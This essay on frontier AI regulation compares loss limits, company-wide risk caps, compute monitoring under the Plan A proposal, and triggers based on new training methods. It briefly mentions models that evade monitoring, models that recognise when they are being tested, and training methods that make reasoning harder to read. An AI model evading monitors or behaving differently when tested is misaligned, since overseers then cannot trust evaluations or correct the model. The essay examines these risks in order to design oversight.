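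Cheating is harder to deal with, because a company could give a very capable model a high loss. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gave no probability to the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler ones. To catch them, auditors would have to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Enforcing a loss limit therefore requires some review of training methods.

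Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

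Strict EU rules on gene editing similarly gave crop breeders an incentive to use random mutagenesis instead. Moving to reinforcement learning takes effort, though. Epoch AI explains that scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing and high-quality data, which take time to produce. That is why OpenAI couldn't keep adding post-training to GPT-5 until it had used as much computing as GPT-4.5.

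Ivanov found that open-weight models kept improving at a fixed loss, but about half as fast. If closed models behave the same way, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because companies would have more reason to work on everything the limit doesn't cover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

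They also worry that, while a limit holds, a company could stockpile better pretraining algorithms without using them in a frontier model. If methods improve sixfold a year and the limit lasts a year, the company could make a sixfold gain in efficiency as soon as the limit ended or it broke its promise. A thief could make the same gain earlier by stealing the algorithms. They would therefore also limit progress in pretraining algorithms, but they support Pachocki's proposal even without this added limit, because time gained now may be worth more than time lost later.

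Kaplan would measure three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to verify the results. The first two measurements are tests of trained models, which would cover reinforcement learning but come later than a measurement of loss.

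### Rules for the whole company

A rule can also apply to the developer instead of to a model or a method. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's overall risks without approving every loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this approach to AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting regulation of companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development. California's extra duties for high-revenue companies are a small step in this direction.

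The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious version, which it considers the best regime if done well. Outside assessors would estimate the total risk from a company's activities, and the government would set a maximum, for example less than a 1% existential risk per month. Even that limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12).

This kind of rule covers models that a company never releases, careless tests, weak security and dangerous training methods, because all of them add to the company's total risk. It also changes which methods a company wants to use. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's risk level. A regulator could therefore reward readable reasoning without listing forbidden architectures.

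However, nobody knows how to measure existential risk to within 1% a month. Two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the company would prefer the lower one. The AI Futures Project admits that an incompetent or malicious government could also misuse such a subjective standard more easily than a cap on computing power. A simpler rule, such as requiring companies to show assessors every large training run and every major change in method, would be somewhat less flexible but much easier to check.

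A rule that selects companies by spending or revenue would also miss low-budget followers, such as the researchers who trained s1 in 26 minutes, even though it would cover OpenAI. This gap is acceptable if the most dangerous abilities appear first at large companies and followers need several months to catch up. The rule doesn't work if a new method lets a small group get ahead, or if someone improves a downloaded model.

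### Plan A: open methods and monitored chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, proposes making new training methods public as part of an international effort to slow the development of the most capable AI. As backslashN summarises the argument, governments could safely let everyone see algorithmic progress if they monitored every computing cluster big enough to make dangerous use of it. Another reader in the same thread describes the sharing as compulsory.

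Inspecting computing clusters can work only if the largest cluster someone could hide is smaller than the smallest one that could train a dangerous model. As long as that is true, publishing a training method does little harm, because anyone with enough chips to train a dangerous model with it is under inspection.

But published methods narrow the gap. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training, or roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 8,000 chips running for a year. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same result would take about 1,300 chips a year later and 220 the year after that. Hiding 220 chips is much easier than hiding 8,000. The countries in the agreement would therefore have to make their own AI safe, or prepare good defences, before hidden clusters could do serious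 harm.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train makes monitoring computing power look more difficult. backslashN asks whether unmonitored computing will soon be dangerous or already is. Another reader concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. Even if training methods became six times more efficient, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would still take about 13,000 chips running for a year.

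The disclosure weakens Plan A but does not refute it. Whether the plan works depends on how much computing power the first really dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows, and how fast methods improve afterwards. If that rate stays at sixfold or higher, a policy of openness has only a few years to work, and governments would have a stronger reason to keep at least the most important methods secret.

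### The targets side by side

No target does well on every count, and several of these ratings depend on how much access auditors get.

| Target | Timing | Visible to a regulator? | Resistance to evasion | False alarms | Cost to open science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Can come before any model exists | Poorly, unless the company reports it | Low: small tests are easy to hide, and methods are easy to relabel | Very many among papers, far fewer among methods about to be scaled up | High for approval before publication, low for a confidential notice |
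| Finished model | Mostly after training | Well, with access to the model | Fairly high, but lower if the model recognises tests | Few | Low, except for open-weight releases |
| Computing in one run | Before the run | Well, in large data centres | Falling, because of distillation, post-training and split runs | Large but harmless models | Low |
| Share of computing for research | Continuous | Only through audited company records | Medium with strong audits, otherwise low | Safety work that also raises capability | Low to medium |
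| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining | Well, with shared test texts | Low unless auditors read the code | Models that predict text well but do little harm | Low |
| Whole developer | Continuous | Well, since there are few large companies | Medium: work can move to smaller firms | Harmless work at large companies | Low |
| Large clusters, with open methods | Before the run | Well, except for hidden clusters | Falls as methods improve | Few | Very low |

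Finished models and whole developers are the best targets overall. Model tests measure the danger most directly, and developers are few enough for a regulator to know them all. But model tests often come late, and an assessor who watches a whole company still has to know when something important has changed.

### Using a new method as a trigger

A new method can supply that signal. As in the EU's crop reform, the method would bring a case into the system, and the properties of the resulting model would decide what happens next. A law along these lines might cover only companies above a certain level of research spending, and it might apply when one of them decides to use a method in a large run that:

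- more than doubles the efficiency of training in the company's own tests at several sizes;
- lets a model do much more reasoning without writing it down; or
- makes it practical to train a large model at scattered sites.

The company would then notify government testers, train small models with and without the new method for comparison, pause the large training run partway through for extra tests, and run the full set of tests again at the end. The trigger would have to count the total of smaller improvements since the last full review, or a company could make a large gain in many small steps without setting it off.

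Such a trigger doesn't have to be very accurate, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ordinary tests catch 70% of dangerous models, deeper tests catch 90%, and the trigger picks out the methods behind 80% of them. The deeper tests then catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of all dangerous models, and ordinary tests catch another 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, for a total of 86%. If the trigger picked out the methods behind only half of the dangerous models, the total would still be 80%, compared with 70% for ordinary tests alone. Missing a method would do more harm if a review of methods replaced model tests, because the resulting models would then not get even the ordinary tests.

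The extra work looks manageable too. In the earlier example, a reviewer flagged 12 or 13 of the 100 methods that developers scaled up. At two weeks each, that is about 25 weeks of expert time.

The figures are based on the assumption that dangerous models are equally easy to test whether or not the trigger picks them out, which may be wrong. A method whose importance nobody recognises may also produce abilities that nobody thinks to test for. If ordinary tests caught only 30% of the models that the trigger missed, the total in the first example would fall from 86% to 78%.

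Companies would also argue about what counts as a new method, as breeders in Canada do about novel traits. A regulator could avoid part of that argument by looking at effects. If a model predicts text much better than its training compute would suggest, the company has probably improved its pretraining. If a model becomes much more capable but predicts text no better, as happened between GPT-4o and o1, something has changed in post-training or in how the model uses computing power to answer. An evaluator who measured both text prediction and capability could demand an explanation without knowing in advance which method to look for, even while the company was still working with small models.

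This wouldn't catch a method that leaves both numbers unchanged but makes a model's reasoning harder to read. To catch one, the evaluator would also need to see the architecture and the training recipe. Kaplan's test of whether models can evade monitoring would be a second check, but only after training had produced a model.
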